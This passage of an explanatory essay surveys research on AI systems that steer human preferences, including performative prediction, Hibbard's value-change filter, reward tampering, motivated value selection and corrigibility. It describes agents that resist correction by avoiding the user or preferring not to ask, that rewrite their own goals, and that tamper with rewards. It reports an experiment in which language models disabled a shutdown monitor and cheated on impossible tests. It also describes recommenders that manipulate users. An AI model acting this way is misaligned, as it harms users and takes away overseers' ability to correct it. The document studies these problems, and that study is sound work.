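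*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways to reduce loss: learning, which means predicting people better as they are, and steering, which means moving them to where they are easier to predict. If Alice stayed as she is at the stable point, switching to the optimal model would raise the loss from 0.1875 to 0.1944. Her response to the switch then lowers it by 0.0111, so all of the advantage comes from steering. A developer who searches for the optimal point therefore has a reason to change people, much like the planners discussed earlier. Ordinary retraining isn't aimed at such changes, but it can still cause them.

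Influence doesn't always create this gap. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives a traffic example in which the stable point is also optimal. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a trip takes 30 minutes in the sun and 42 in the rain, and each minute the forecast adds above 30 deters enough drivers to shorten the trip by half a minute. On a rainy day, a forecast of 42 minutes produces a trip of 36, a forecast of 36 produces 39, and retraining converges on 38, at which point the trip does take 38 minutes. No model can do better than a forecast that is exactly right. Alice's choices, however, are partly random, so making her less random can always reduce the loss.

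### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most they can shift when the model's parameters move by one unit. The curvature γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upward as the parameters move away from their best values. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. Retraining converges when people respond weakly enough to changes in the model, compared with how sharply the loss curves upward. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of the distance.

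When any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose an app predicts the chance that a restaurant will be full. If the prediction is above 50%, everyone stays away, and otherwise everyone turns up. If the app retrains each day on the previous night alone, its predictions will alternate between 0% and 100% forever, because no stable point exists.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that retrained its credit model while applicants adjusted their finances to look safer. They used records of 18,357 people and let applicants change three of the ten features, including the number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could change these features only slightly, and diverged when they could change them a lot. The mathematical conditions for convergence seem stricter than necessary. A slower method, which takes one small step per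 round instead of refitting the model completely, also converged when applicants responded weakly, even though none of the response strengths tested met the condition under which the researchers had proved that it would converge.

Under similar conditions, weak influence also keeps the stable and optimal points close together, but in general they can be far apart. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite earlier constructions in which the stable model has the highest loss of any model.

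### Stability without assumptions about people

Farina and Perdomo's main result drops the assumptions about how people respond. It concerns online algorithms, which update a model after each new observation. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

According to the theorem, first posted in February 2026, if a developer runs any such algorithm for T rounds and then picks one of the T versions at random, the resulting mixture is approximately stable. On average, no single model would beat the mixture by more than the regret divided by T on the data the mixture produces. This holds even if people's behaviour jumps, as it does at the restaurant.

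If the restaurant app first predicts 0 and then fits each new prediction to all past nights, its next predictions are 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, settling near 0.5. But the restaurant is still packed one night and empty the next.

A second theorem is more relevant to Alice. The original framework assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whatever people used before it. That is unrealistic if an assistant has lasting effects. Farina and Perdomo also allow the data to depend on every earlier version, and they prove that no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that actually appeared.

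However, the comparison uses the data that were actually collected, and doesn't account for how Alice would have behaved if she had used another model from the start. An assistant that had slowly locked her in could therefore still satisfy the guarantee. The standard no-regret guarantees for methods such as gradient descent also require convex losses, which have no dips where training can get stuck short of the minimum. The losses of large neural networks generally aren't convex.

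### Stable signals

The older results mostly cover weak influence, but a recommender can very strongly influence what people watch. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can still converge to something sensible if outcomes keep some component that doesn't depend on the model. Hardt calls this component the stable signal.

Suppose the average time that people watch a video is s + b·f, where f is the platform's prediction, s is the stable signal and b is the strength of the feedback. The signal might reflect the quality of the video. The prediction matters because the platform displays videos more prominently when it expects people to watch them for longer. Hardt adds a penalty of d times the squared prediction to the loss, which discourages large predictions. Developers normally use such penalties, known as regularisation, to help a model generalise to new data,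 but here the penalty keeps the feedback under control. Each round of retraining then gives

f(t+1) = (s + b·f(t)) / (1 + d)

When b is positive and smaller than 1 + d, the predictions converge to s/(1 + d − b). If b is the same for every video, each video's limit is the same multiple of its stable signal, so the videos end up in the right order.

In this numerical example, a documentary has a stable signal of 8 minutes and a prank video has a signal of 4. The feedback is strong (b = 2), and the platform starts by wrongly ranking the prank video first. The table compares retraining with and without a penalty of d = 4.

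| Round | Documentary, penalty | Prank, penalty | Documentary, no penalty | Prank, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 4.80 | 12 | 24 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 2.72 | 32 | 52 |
| 3 | 2.62 | 1.89 | 72 | 108 |
| Long run | 2.67 | 1.33 | No limit | No limit |

With the penalty, the documentary overtakes the prank video in the third round and stays ahead. Without it, the predictions grow forever and the prank video always leads. There is a stable point without the penalty, but it requires predicting −8 and −4 minutes, and retraining moves away from it.

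Retraining preserves only the direction of the signal, meaning the proportions between the predictions. In the long run, people watch the documentary for 13.3 minutes, five times as long as the platform predicts. This error has little effect on ranking videos, but it would be a serious problem for an assistant that had to decide whether Alice's wish for a quiet evening was strong enough to justify cancelling her plans.

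Convergence can also be slow. In Hardt's example, a click depends 90% on how the platform ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality, and retraining eventually leads the platform to rank by quality. If the gap between the platform's ranking and a ranking by quality shrinks by a tenth each round, removing 90% of it takes 22 rounds, or nearly two years of monthly retraining.

A more serious problem occurs when the platform influences some choices more than others. If the signals and penalty stay the same, but people watch the documentary purely on its merits (b = 0) while the prank video depends heavily on promotion (b = 3), the predictions converge to 1.6 for the documentary and 2 for the prank video, so the ranking is permanently wrong. Hardt's analysis covers this case and shows that the limit no longer has to point in the direction of the signal. For human preferences, uneven influence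 seems much more likely than equal influence, and the error favours whatever the system can influence most.

Hardt offers a simple way to estimate the influence. In the run with the penalty, the prediction for the documentary rises by 0.40 and then by 0.16. The ratio of the second step to the first is 0.4, and multiplying it by 1 + d gives b = 2. A company could in principle calculate this from three successive versions of its model, separately for each kind of choice. But the method assumes that nothing else is changing. If people's tastes are also drifting for outside reasons, the ratio reflects that drift as well as the system's influence.

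### When preferences follow the model

In Hardt's examples, the outcome is a click or viewing time. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models preferences directly. In each round, a generative model produces candidates, users pick the ones they prefer, and the developer retrains the model on their picks. The users' preferences then move a little towards the average of what the new model produces.

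If the developer trains only on these picks, the process has many possible end points. In each one, the model produces only one kind of output and users want exactly that. Wei and colleagues prove that an option will take over completely if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' preferences. They call this "winner lock-in".

They tested this with an image generator and simulated users. When the users initially wanted aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially wanted cats, cats came to dominate. This shows that the generator can collapse, but it is weak evidence that preferences changed, because the users were getting what they had wanted from the start. Their preferences moved by 1% of the remaining distance per round, so in 20 rounds they could cover less than a fifth of the original distance.

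Mixing in outside data prevents the collapse. Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough of it, the model and the users converge to the same end point wherever they started. In their experiment, 90% of the training images came from an evenly balanced collection, and the output stayed close to balanced for both groups of users. But with the experiment's settings, the proof would apply only if the model's own output made up at most about one part in ten billion of the training data, and they used 10%.

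A single end point is disturbing, even if it sounds safer than winner lock-in, because people's original preferences have no effect on the outcome. The outside data and the mixing proportion determine what everyone ends up wanting. Wei and colleagues treat this as an opportunity and give a method for choosing the data so that, for example, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each keep at least 8% of the output with little sacrifice. This is harmless for pictures of frogs, but if the data concerned political opinions, whoever chose it would be choosing what people came to believe.

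Hardt proves a related result for language models, in which the stable signal is fresh human text. If a tenth of each round's training data is fresh text and the rest comes from the latest model, the model's remaining difference from the human text shrinks by a tenth each round. But the fresh text has to come from people the model hasn't influenced, and the co-writing experiments suggest such text is becoming harder to find.

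### Are the people better off?

When retraining converges, the model fits the people it has helped to shape. Bob, whom the system kept as a conspiracy theorist, was at a stable point in this sense. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data never contradict the model.

A low loss doesn't show that people are doing well either. Some schools predict which pupils are likely to drop out and then help them. If the help works, the pupils graduate and the predictions turn out wrong. A school that judged its model only by its accuracy after deployment would prefer one whose warnings changed nothing. The same measure would count against an assistant whose warning about Alice's diet led her to change her habits.

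Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, in models of lending and similar decisions, the optimal decision rule can burden people most when they are assumed to respond as standard economic theory predicts, compared with a broad class of other assumptions about their behaviour.

How much a company can gain by steering people depends on its performative power, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define as the largest average change it could cause in people's data through the actions available to it. A company with no performative power can learn from people's data but can't steer them. In a simple economic model, performative power is greatest for a monopoly, increases with personalisation, and disappears when two firms offer perfectly interchangeable services. An assistant with months of notes about Alice is personalised and hard to replace, so its maker probably has a lot of performative power.

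Hardt's theorem is the most hopeful of these results for value learning, but it depends on some part of human preference that the system cannot change. If Alice's wants depended entirely on her assistant, the signal would be zero, and retraining with a penalty would shrink every prediction to zero. Such a part probably exists, since Kanwal and Tran's review suggests that people's abstract values change slowly, and an assistant is unlikely to change basic wants such as Alice's hunger.

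The theorem also covers signals that change over time. If the signal settles, and the feedback is equal and steady, retraining converges to the signal's final direction, whatever caused the change. So if months of soothing had altered what Alice values most deeply, retraining would converge to the altered values.

Even if no system could change one of Alice's preferences, that preference might not be the one that should guide her assistant. Her taste for fries may be very hard to change, while her resolution to eat well is new and easy to talk her out of. Retraining would then converge on her taste for fries.

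## Can a system update its values and still judge plans by today's people?

A retrained system learns from people it has already influenced. In the 2015 edition of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard addressed the error he had admitted in 2012 by proposing a system that scores each plan by the values people hold before the plan begins. The system keeps relearning those values as people change.

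### Watching before acting

Hibbard argues that only a very capable machine could learn human values accurately, but that such a machine is dangerous until it has learned them. He therefore splits the work between two systems. The first only observes people, for as long as its designers choose, and then reports the model that best explains what it saw, taking into account how plausible each model was beforehand.

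The model also has to cover how people respond to a machine, which the first system can't learn unless some machine interacts with them. So Hibbard gives each person a simple assistant that talks only to that person. No assistant learns enough about society to manipulate it, but the first system sees all the conversations. Hibbard argues that a false report wouldn't improve the first system's success, which depends only on how well the model fits a record that is already complete.

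That argument doesn't cover the influence of the simple assistants. If the results of the co-writing experiments hold more generally, people who have talked to an assistant for years will have picked up some of its opinions, and the first model of their values will include those opinions.

The second system acts, and it judges a possible future by asking the modelled people to rate it from 0 to 1 and averaging their ratings. Hibbard uses models because a planner has to compare far more futures than real people could look at. He also doubts that people can write down their values as rules. In experiments he cites, men chose which of two photographs of women they preferred. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph, and many of the men readily explained why they had chosen it.

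### A utility function with three arguments

Hibbard calls the resulting reward function a utility function. In its simplest form, it would repeat the mistake of his 2001 proposal, because a plan could raise its rating by changing the raters. He prevents this by giving the function three arguments:

u(record, judges, future)

The record is the data the system used to learn its model. The second argument sets the date whose people act as judges, and the third is the future they rate. The judges can come from a different date than that future, so today's people can rate a future in which they have changed.

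Suppose Alice's assistant is choosing between two plans, with these made-up ratings.

| Plan | Rating by today's Alice | Rating by Alice after the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help her eat well | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Soothe her worries about her health | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Future judges prefer soothing to helping by 0.9 to 0.7, while present judges prefer helping by 0.7 to 0.3. With present judges, the assistant may still correctly predict that soothing would leave her delighted, but that future delight doesn't count toward the plan's score.

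The system gets such a rating by running its model twice. One run simulates the future, and the other simulates today's Alice, who explores that future through interactive images and sound and then rates it. Hibbard concedes that people judge a life less accurately by seeing it than by living it. Derek, the reluctant poet, might tour his future, see that his future self hates it and still rate it highly.

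If the system always judged plans by the values of people at one date, it would again have a fixed model of human values. Hibbard thought that would be a catastrophe, because people's values will change as they become richer and better educated. Few people today would want the world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. So the system has to relearn people's values periodically, perhaps at every step, and then judge plans by the people of that later date.

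### The value-change filter

These updates conflict with the system's planning. A system trying to satisfy today's judges may predict that tomorrow's judges will want something else. The scheduled update would then interfere with its plan, so it has a reason to delete the update from its program.

Hibbard's remedy is for the system to learn what its actions are worth from experience, much as DeepMind's Atari player learned from game scores. The system keeps a record of its past actions and scores the results of each one by the values people held just before it. It then learns to predict these scores. Because later actions in the record are scored by later values, the predictions already account for updates to those values, and the system has less reason to prevent them.

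However, moving the date forward brings back the original temptation, since a change the system makes in people today could make tomorrow's judges more generous. Hibbard therefore adds a filter that compares two ratings of the same results:

δ(n) = rating by people at time n, after the action − rating by people just before the action

Suppose people as they were before an action would rate its outcome 0.5, and people as they are afterwards rate it 0.8. Both groups are rating the same outcome, so the 0.3 difference must come from a change in the people. The filter rejects the action and scores it 0. If both groups had rated the outcome 0.8, the action would have kept that score, so the filter doesn't penalise a system for improving people's lives in ways they already valued.

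People's values may keep changing after the action, so there are many later ratings to compare. Hibbard offers three conditions and leaves the choice to the designer. The strictest rejects an action if any difference is above zero. The second adds the differences and rejects the action if the sum is above zero. The third tests for an upward trend by multiplying the first difference by 1, the second by 2 and so on, then adding the results. The table applies all three to invented cases with four later ratings.

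| Case | Differences | Strict condition | Sum | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting manipulation | +0.3, +0.3, +0.3, +0.3 | Rejected | Rejected (1.2) | Rejected (3.0) |
| Early dislike, later love | −0.3, −0.2, +0.1, +0.3 | Rejected | Accepted (−0.1) | Rejected (0.8) |
| A craze that fades | +0.3, +0.1, −0.1, −0.2 | Rejected | Rejected (0.1) | Accepted (−0.6) |

The second case could be a child who hates practising the piano for a year and then comes to love it, or a cult recruit who resists at first.

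### Manipulators and music teachers

The filter handles the most obvious cases of manipulation well. Soothing Alice scores 0 because it raises her rating of the same life from 0.3 to 0.9. Converting Bob to conspiracy theories fails for the same reason.

A good music teacher can fail as well. Suppose parents send their daughter to music lessons. At first she would rate a life full of music at 0.5, and after some years she rates it at 0.8, the same numbers as for the rejected action above. The lessons score 0, the same as an outcome everybody considers a catastrophe.

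The result changes if she asked for the lessons because she hoped to come to love music. She might then rate that life at 0.8 from the start, and the difference would be zero. The filter allows changes that people already want and blocks those they would endorse only afterwards. That seems a reasonable rule for an assistant dealing with adults, but it is a poor one for education, which often works by showing people things they could not have valued beforehand.

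The filter also works badly for Bob if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system began. Helping him recover would raise his rating of a life without conspiracy theories, so the filter would reject it.

The filter blocks an action only if it leads people to value the results more. It would not stop a system from making the man anxious about dehydration, because his later self rated the outcome lower than his earlier self did, so the difference is negative. After the next update, the system would judge plans by the anxious man's values, which limits the damage but may come too late to undo it. Since the system averages everyone's ratings before comparing them, an action would also pass if it made one person easier to please and another harder to please by the same amount.

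A more basic weakness is that the filter has no inaction baseline. Hibbard describes the difference as the increase attributable to the action, but the formula compares people before and after the action, not with and without it. Suppose Alice's assistant arranges quiet evenings for her, and she comes to like them more because her new job is exhausting. The assistant would lose all credit for the evenings, even though the job caused the change.

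The filter also works on the record of past actions, so the system has to try a form of manipulation, or something similar enough to generalise from, before it can learn that the manipulation scores 0.

Hibbard shows that a simpler agent, which applies the filter to imagined futures and has unlimited computing power, would not choose to rewrite its own goals. He acknowledges that he has no such proof for the system that learns from its record, and he doubts that anyone could prove it for a machine in the real world. He also lists eight separate mechanisms in the full proposal and warns that anything so complex probably contains errors.

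### Optimising the current reward function

Other researchers have studied a simpler relative of this design, in which the system scores every future by the reward function it has now. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, call this current-RF optimisation (RF stands for reward function) and cite Hibbard's work among its sources. If R(s; θ) is the reward for state s under reward function θ, a standard agent maximises the first sum below, and an agent that uses the current reward function maximises the second:

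Σ R(s(t); θ(t))

Σ R(s(t); θ(now))

The standard agent can increase its total by changing θ. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets the program replace its goal with a rule that always returns the highest score, after which it has no reason to play well. With the second sum, the program would gain nothing from the replacement, because its present goal is to win at chess and its altered self would lose.

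Agents that use the current reward function still differ in what they expect to happen after an update. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares these agents in a small grid with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also change it by standing on certain squares.

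| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects its later actions to serve | Best behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The reward function at each moment | The later reward function | Changes the settings to reward both, then collects both |
| Considers updates | The current reward function | The later reward function | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Ignores updates | The current reward function | The current reward function | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds once corrected |

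The agent that considers updates predicts that it would stop collecting rocks if the user corrected it. Its current reward function counts that as a loss, so it avoids the user. The agent that ignores updates plans as though its reward function will never change, so it has no reason to avoid passing the user.

An agent that ignores future updates to its values plans inconsistently. It may push rocks into the goal area and later have to drag them out to make room for diamonds. Alice's assistant might sign a one-year contract for salad deliveries the day before she changes her mind, even if it had good reason to expect the change.

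An agent that ignores the effects of modifying itself might also damage its own program by accident, since Everitt and colleagues prove in the 2016 paper that it is indifferent to such modifications. The 2021 paper concludes that the choice between an agent that ignores updates and one that considers them depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning, a common training method, may naturally produce agents that ignore updates, while some variants of SARSA, a similar method, may produce agents that consider them.

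These results assume that the reward function is private, meaning it cannot directly affect the rest of the world. That is plausible for a few numbers in a computer but false of Alice's preferences, which determine what she eats. An assistant whose current reward function favours salad may therefore still gain by putting her off burgers, just as the other system gained by making the man anxious about dehydration.

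### Why a system might refuse to learn

Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a system a reason to preserve that goal. Hibbard proved a version of this in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), where an agent that maximises utility does not choose to modify its own utility function. The result is reassuring for anyone worried that a machine will replace its goal with something trivial, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to correct the machine or have it learn its values gradually. Everitt and colleagues point out in the 2016 paper that such an agent would want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

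Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, names the problem and illustrates it with a deliberately absurd example borrowed from a comedy sketch. An agent considers it equally likely that it should bake cakes or that it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts.

If the system doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by its present, divided values. If it asks, half the time it will learn that cake is right and bake one, worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 by those same values. The other half of the time it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. The average is 1, so it prefers not to ask.

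The agent's mistake is to judge its later actions by its present values. If it judged them by the values it would hold when it took them, asking would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it would ask.

This repair isn't enough if the agent can guess the answer. If it already knows it would hear "cake", asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying ignorant still leads to three deaths, worth 1.5. Armstrong's solution, called conservation of expected ethics, is that no action may change the agent's expectation of how likely each set of values is to be correct. An agent that knows what it would hear must therefore already believe it. The rule also has to hold given any further fact, because otherwise the agent could gain by avoiding hints such as "the right option is the harder one".

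Armstrong was not sure how to build an agent that obeys this rule. The rule also treats the correct values as a fact to be discovered, so it handles Alice learning what her preferences are better than it handles her preferences changing. The same limitation applies to an approach in the 2021 paper, in which the agent treats people's feedback as evidence about a single intended reward function. Such an agent has an incentive to seek informative feedback, but Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate people forcefully to get more, or ignore a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative.

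Hibbard sees motivated value selection as one case of a wider inconsistency between what an agent maximises and what its program makes it do. For example, an agent that maximises utility under a constraint has a reason to remove the constraint. He proposes learning from the scored record to resolve this inconsistency.

### Making updates cost nothing

Armstrong also describes a more direct fix, which compensates the agent for each change of values. When its goal changes from u to v, its new score becomes

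v − (expected v after the change) + (expected u without the change)

Suppose an assistant expects 10 points if it keeps its old goal and 4 if it switches to a new one. After the switch, it scores v − 4 + 10, where v is the number of points it earns under the new goal. It expects v to be 4, so it expects a total of 10 either way and gains nothing by blocking the update or bringing it about.

Indifference also creates problems. The agent has no incentive to learn, and it would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. It might also let the machinery that updates its values decay, or build other agents without that machinery.

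*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) offers a newer method for making a system accept updates sent through designated channels. The system can refuse any update without penalty, so it has no reason to sacrifice reward to prevent one in some other way. Its reward for each action is a prediction of how well its old goal would do if it took that action and refused the update, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Since the prediction assumes refusal even when the system accepts, accepting doesn't lower the reward, and the bonus makes it the better choice.

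In the August 2026 version of the paper, Hudson tried this on three language models using only instructions. The models had to write code that passed impossible tests, and were told a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When they knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time, compared with 1.0% when they were instructed to pursue the transformed goal. They still cheated on about 92% of tasks, as intended, because the method changes how a system responds to correction and not what it is trying to do.

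Hudson notes that Carroll and colleagues ask which of a person's preferences a system should serve, while this method concerns whether the system accepts updates at all. Both questions need an answer, because a compliant assistant that has soothed Alice for a year will accept any update she sends, even if the soothing has changed what she wants.

### Simulated people today

Nobody can compute Hibbard's equations exactly, because they require searching for the best model of human society and then summing over enormous numbers of possible futures. He suggests sampling some of the futures and dividing the model into parts, such as one for each person.

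Language models now supply a rough version of those parts. A digital twin is a model that answers new questions as a particular person would, based on that person's earlier answers. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), twins based on interviews and surveys reproduced people's answers to a large American social survey 86% as often as the people themselves did. Another set, drawing on more than 500 answers per person, predicted 71.7% of answers correctly, about 87.7% of the human benchmark, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers tested.

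The usual way of training a chatbot may make it less suitable for building such twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites tests in which post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, consistently made models behave less like people. Telling an ordinary chat model to adopt a persona did not improve its predictions about individuals.

It is also hard to intuit where digital twins go wrong. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a survey in which respondents read descriptions of five experiments and predicted the average results for people and for twins. Their predictions were consistently more accurate for people. A designer who relied on common sense to check how modelled judges would react could easily be wrong.

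With these tools, a company could already try a crude form of the value-change filter. It could build a twin of Alice in January, keep it unchanged, build another in June, and ask both to rate her life in June. The January twin would represent Alice as she was before the assistant influenced her.

However, random errors would make the strictest condition almost useless. Suppose the assistant changed nothing and every rating contains an independent error. With nine later ratings, the action would pass only if the January rating happened to be the highest of the ten, which would occur one time in ten. Averaging over millions of people would shrink the errors without improving those odds, because the condition depends only on whether a difference is above zero. A practical filter would have to tolerate small increases, and a system could then change people gradually, by less than the tolerance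 at each step.

The bigger difficulty is that a planner comparing millions of futures by the twins' ratings would tend to pick the ones the twins overrate, just as language models trained hard against a reward model tend to produce answers it overrates. Researchers have mostly tested the twins on questions that real people have also answered, with nobody searching for answers the twins get wrong. They can check a twin's survey answer against the person's, but if the twin rates a future thirty years away that the real Alice has never considered, they would have no answer of hers to compare.

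## Can influence on preferences be blocked or penalised?

Hibbard's filter compares people before and after an action, so it can attribute changes to a system that the system didn't cause. Other designs compare people with how they would have been if the system had done nothing, or try to ensure that the system gains nothing by changing them. All of these designs prevent some useful influence, and most still allow some harmful influence.

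### Choosing which parent to ask

A system that learns its reward function while acting on it may be able to choose what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks only one of their parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. The answer permanently sets the child's reward function. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1.

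Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child asks the mother and gets a reward of 10. This is hardly learning, because the child determines the answer by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a process like this riggable, meaning that the learner's actions can change which reward function it should expect to end up with.

Rigging can lead to choices that are bad by every standard the learner is considering. If asking the mother lowers the score by a point in either career, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 by the banker's scores, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's.

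Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of hearing "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But the child still has influence, because when the parents disagree, the career depends on which parent the child asks.

Influence of this kind can be harmful. In another example, a coin flip decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program earns a point if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. The chance that it ends up with a reward for white winning is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The program swaps because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

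If the parents always agree, the child has nothing to steer, and asking either of them just reveals a fact about the world. Armstrong and colleagues call this process uninfluenceable. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | world) such that, after any history h of actions and observations,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | world) P(world | h)

where R is a reward function and the sum runs over the possible worlds. The history matters only as evidence about which world the learner is in. Independent parents fail this test. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the first answer would have to make banking certainly right and the second would have to make it certainly wrong.

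The definition of uninfluenceable is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behaviour, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. The counterpart may use odd reward functions, such as 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's. So even the chess program's swap has a formally uninfluenceable version. The definition ensures that facts outside the learner's control determine the reward function, but the designer still has to pick the right facts.

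### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, a system told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope in the next hour will write its own. If it is instead told to maximise what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched it on, writing its own reward function achieves nothing. In general, the designer picks a default policy, and the system tries to maximise the reward function it would have learned by following that policy, whatever it actually does.

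They tested this on a grid of 12 squares. The money for a banker lay one square above the learner, and the stethoscope for a doctor lay one square below. The father stood one square away and the mother two, and the learner lost 0.1 points each turn. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual learner pursued whichever career she would name. The table gives the standard learner's estimate of its own score, then both learners' scores for each career the mother might name.

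| Parents' answers | Standard learner's own estimate | Standard learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the standard learner walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because its reward function changes only when it hears her. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids them, remains formally undecided and takes the money. When all combinations are equally likely, it asks the father because he is closer. The counterfactual learner does better partly because Armstrong and colleagues used its default policy to define the right answer.

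For Alice, the natural default is to have no assistant. A counterfactual assistant would serve the wishes she would have had without it. It would adapt to drift that would have happened anyway, such as a change in her tastes caused by a new job. But it would ignore a love of cooking that she acquired with its help, even if she was delighted to have it. It might also ignore a complaint about its mistakes, since she would have had nothing to complain about without an assistant.

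Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore decide many details in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking.

The comparison also gets harder over time. After ten years, the Alice who never had an assistant might live in a different city and have different friends. Even if someone could work out what that Alice wanted, it isn't obvious why the real Alice should have to live by it.

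### When should the comparison start?

Carroll and colleagues express a similar idea in their framework of changing reward functions. They score each step by the preferences the person would have had at that step under the inaction baseline:

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ(t) = θ | inaction) R_θ(s(t), a(t), s(t+1))

This protects Bob if he starts out unconverted, because he would keep scoring conspiracy theories at −100 if left alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the result depends on when the comparison starts. He would recover after one step if left alone, so a system that makes a single long plan shows him one more conspiracy theory, which he scores at 100 while still converted, and then stops.

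But the system might make a new plan at every step and compare it with what would happen if it stopped now. Each plan would then start with Bob already converted, and its first step would be to show him one more conspiracy theory, so the system would never stop. A baseline that restarts in the present doesn't penalise what the system has already done to people. A baseline set before the system acted avoids this problem but requires guessing how people's lives would have gone without the system.

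This objective also misses some harm to the people the system serves. In the earlier clickbait example, with ordinary news as the inaction baseline, readers would have stayed trusting, so the objective values three clickbait headlines at 8 points each, for a total of 24, and three news stories at 15. The real readers lose their trust after the first headline and would rate the three headlines at 8 + 2 + 2 = 12. Similarly, Derek would have kept dreaming of being a poet if left alone, so the assistant keeps pushing him into a life he hates.

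A stricter alternative is to ban influence. The system maximises people's scores at each moment, but only through plans that leave every possible course of their preferences exactly as likely as if it did nothing. This protects Derek and prevents the clickbait, but it also makes doing nothing the only best plan in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider. Alice's assistant couldn't suggest a lentil recipe if doing so made her even slightly more likely to enjoy lentils.

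Even this ban has a loophole like the one in the chess game. Suppose that, left alone, Alice has a 50% chance of coming to prefer burgers, regardless of their price. If burgers are cheap half the time, an assistant could make her prefer them when they are cheap and salads when they aren't. She still has a 50% chance of coming to prefer burgers, but the assistant now decides when she does.

### Penalising the shift

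Penalising influence is less strict than banning it, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried this on their simulated recommenders. They chose two preference shifts that they considered reasonably safe and penalised the recommender for departing from them, without trying to define a bad shift. One was no change from users' starting tastes, and the other was the change that random recommendations would cause.

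They measured the departure by how much less a user's chosen items would be worth under the safe tastes. In practice, the recommender's objective was the equally weighted sum of three scores for the same choices. The table compares recommenders with and without the penalty.

| Tastes used for scoring | Long-horizon, no penalty | Long-horizon, penalty | Short-sighted, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.20 |
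| Users' tastes at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 | 3.61 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 | 3.10 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 | 12.90 |

The sum more than doubled for the long-horizon recommender, but the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum, so the increase mainly shows that the training worked. The better evidence is that users' tastes ended up closer to both safe shifts. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, which few companies would consider slight.

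A company would have to calculate the penalty from a fitted model of its users. When the researchers did this in simulation, the penalised recommender reached a true total of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised one trained on the same fitted model. The model ranked the two correctly but estimated the unpenalised one's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. The method also requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, although a somewhat wrong assumption did little harm in the simulation.

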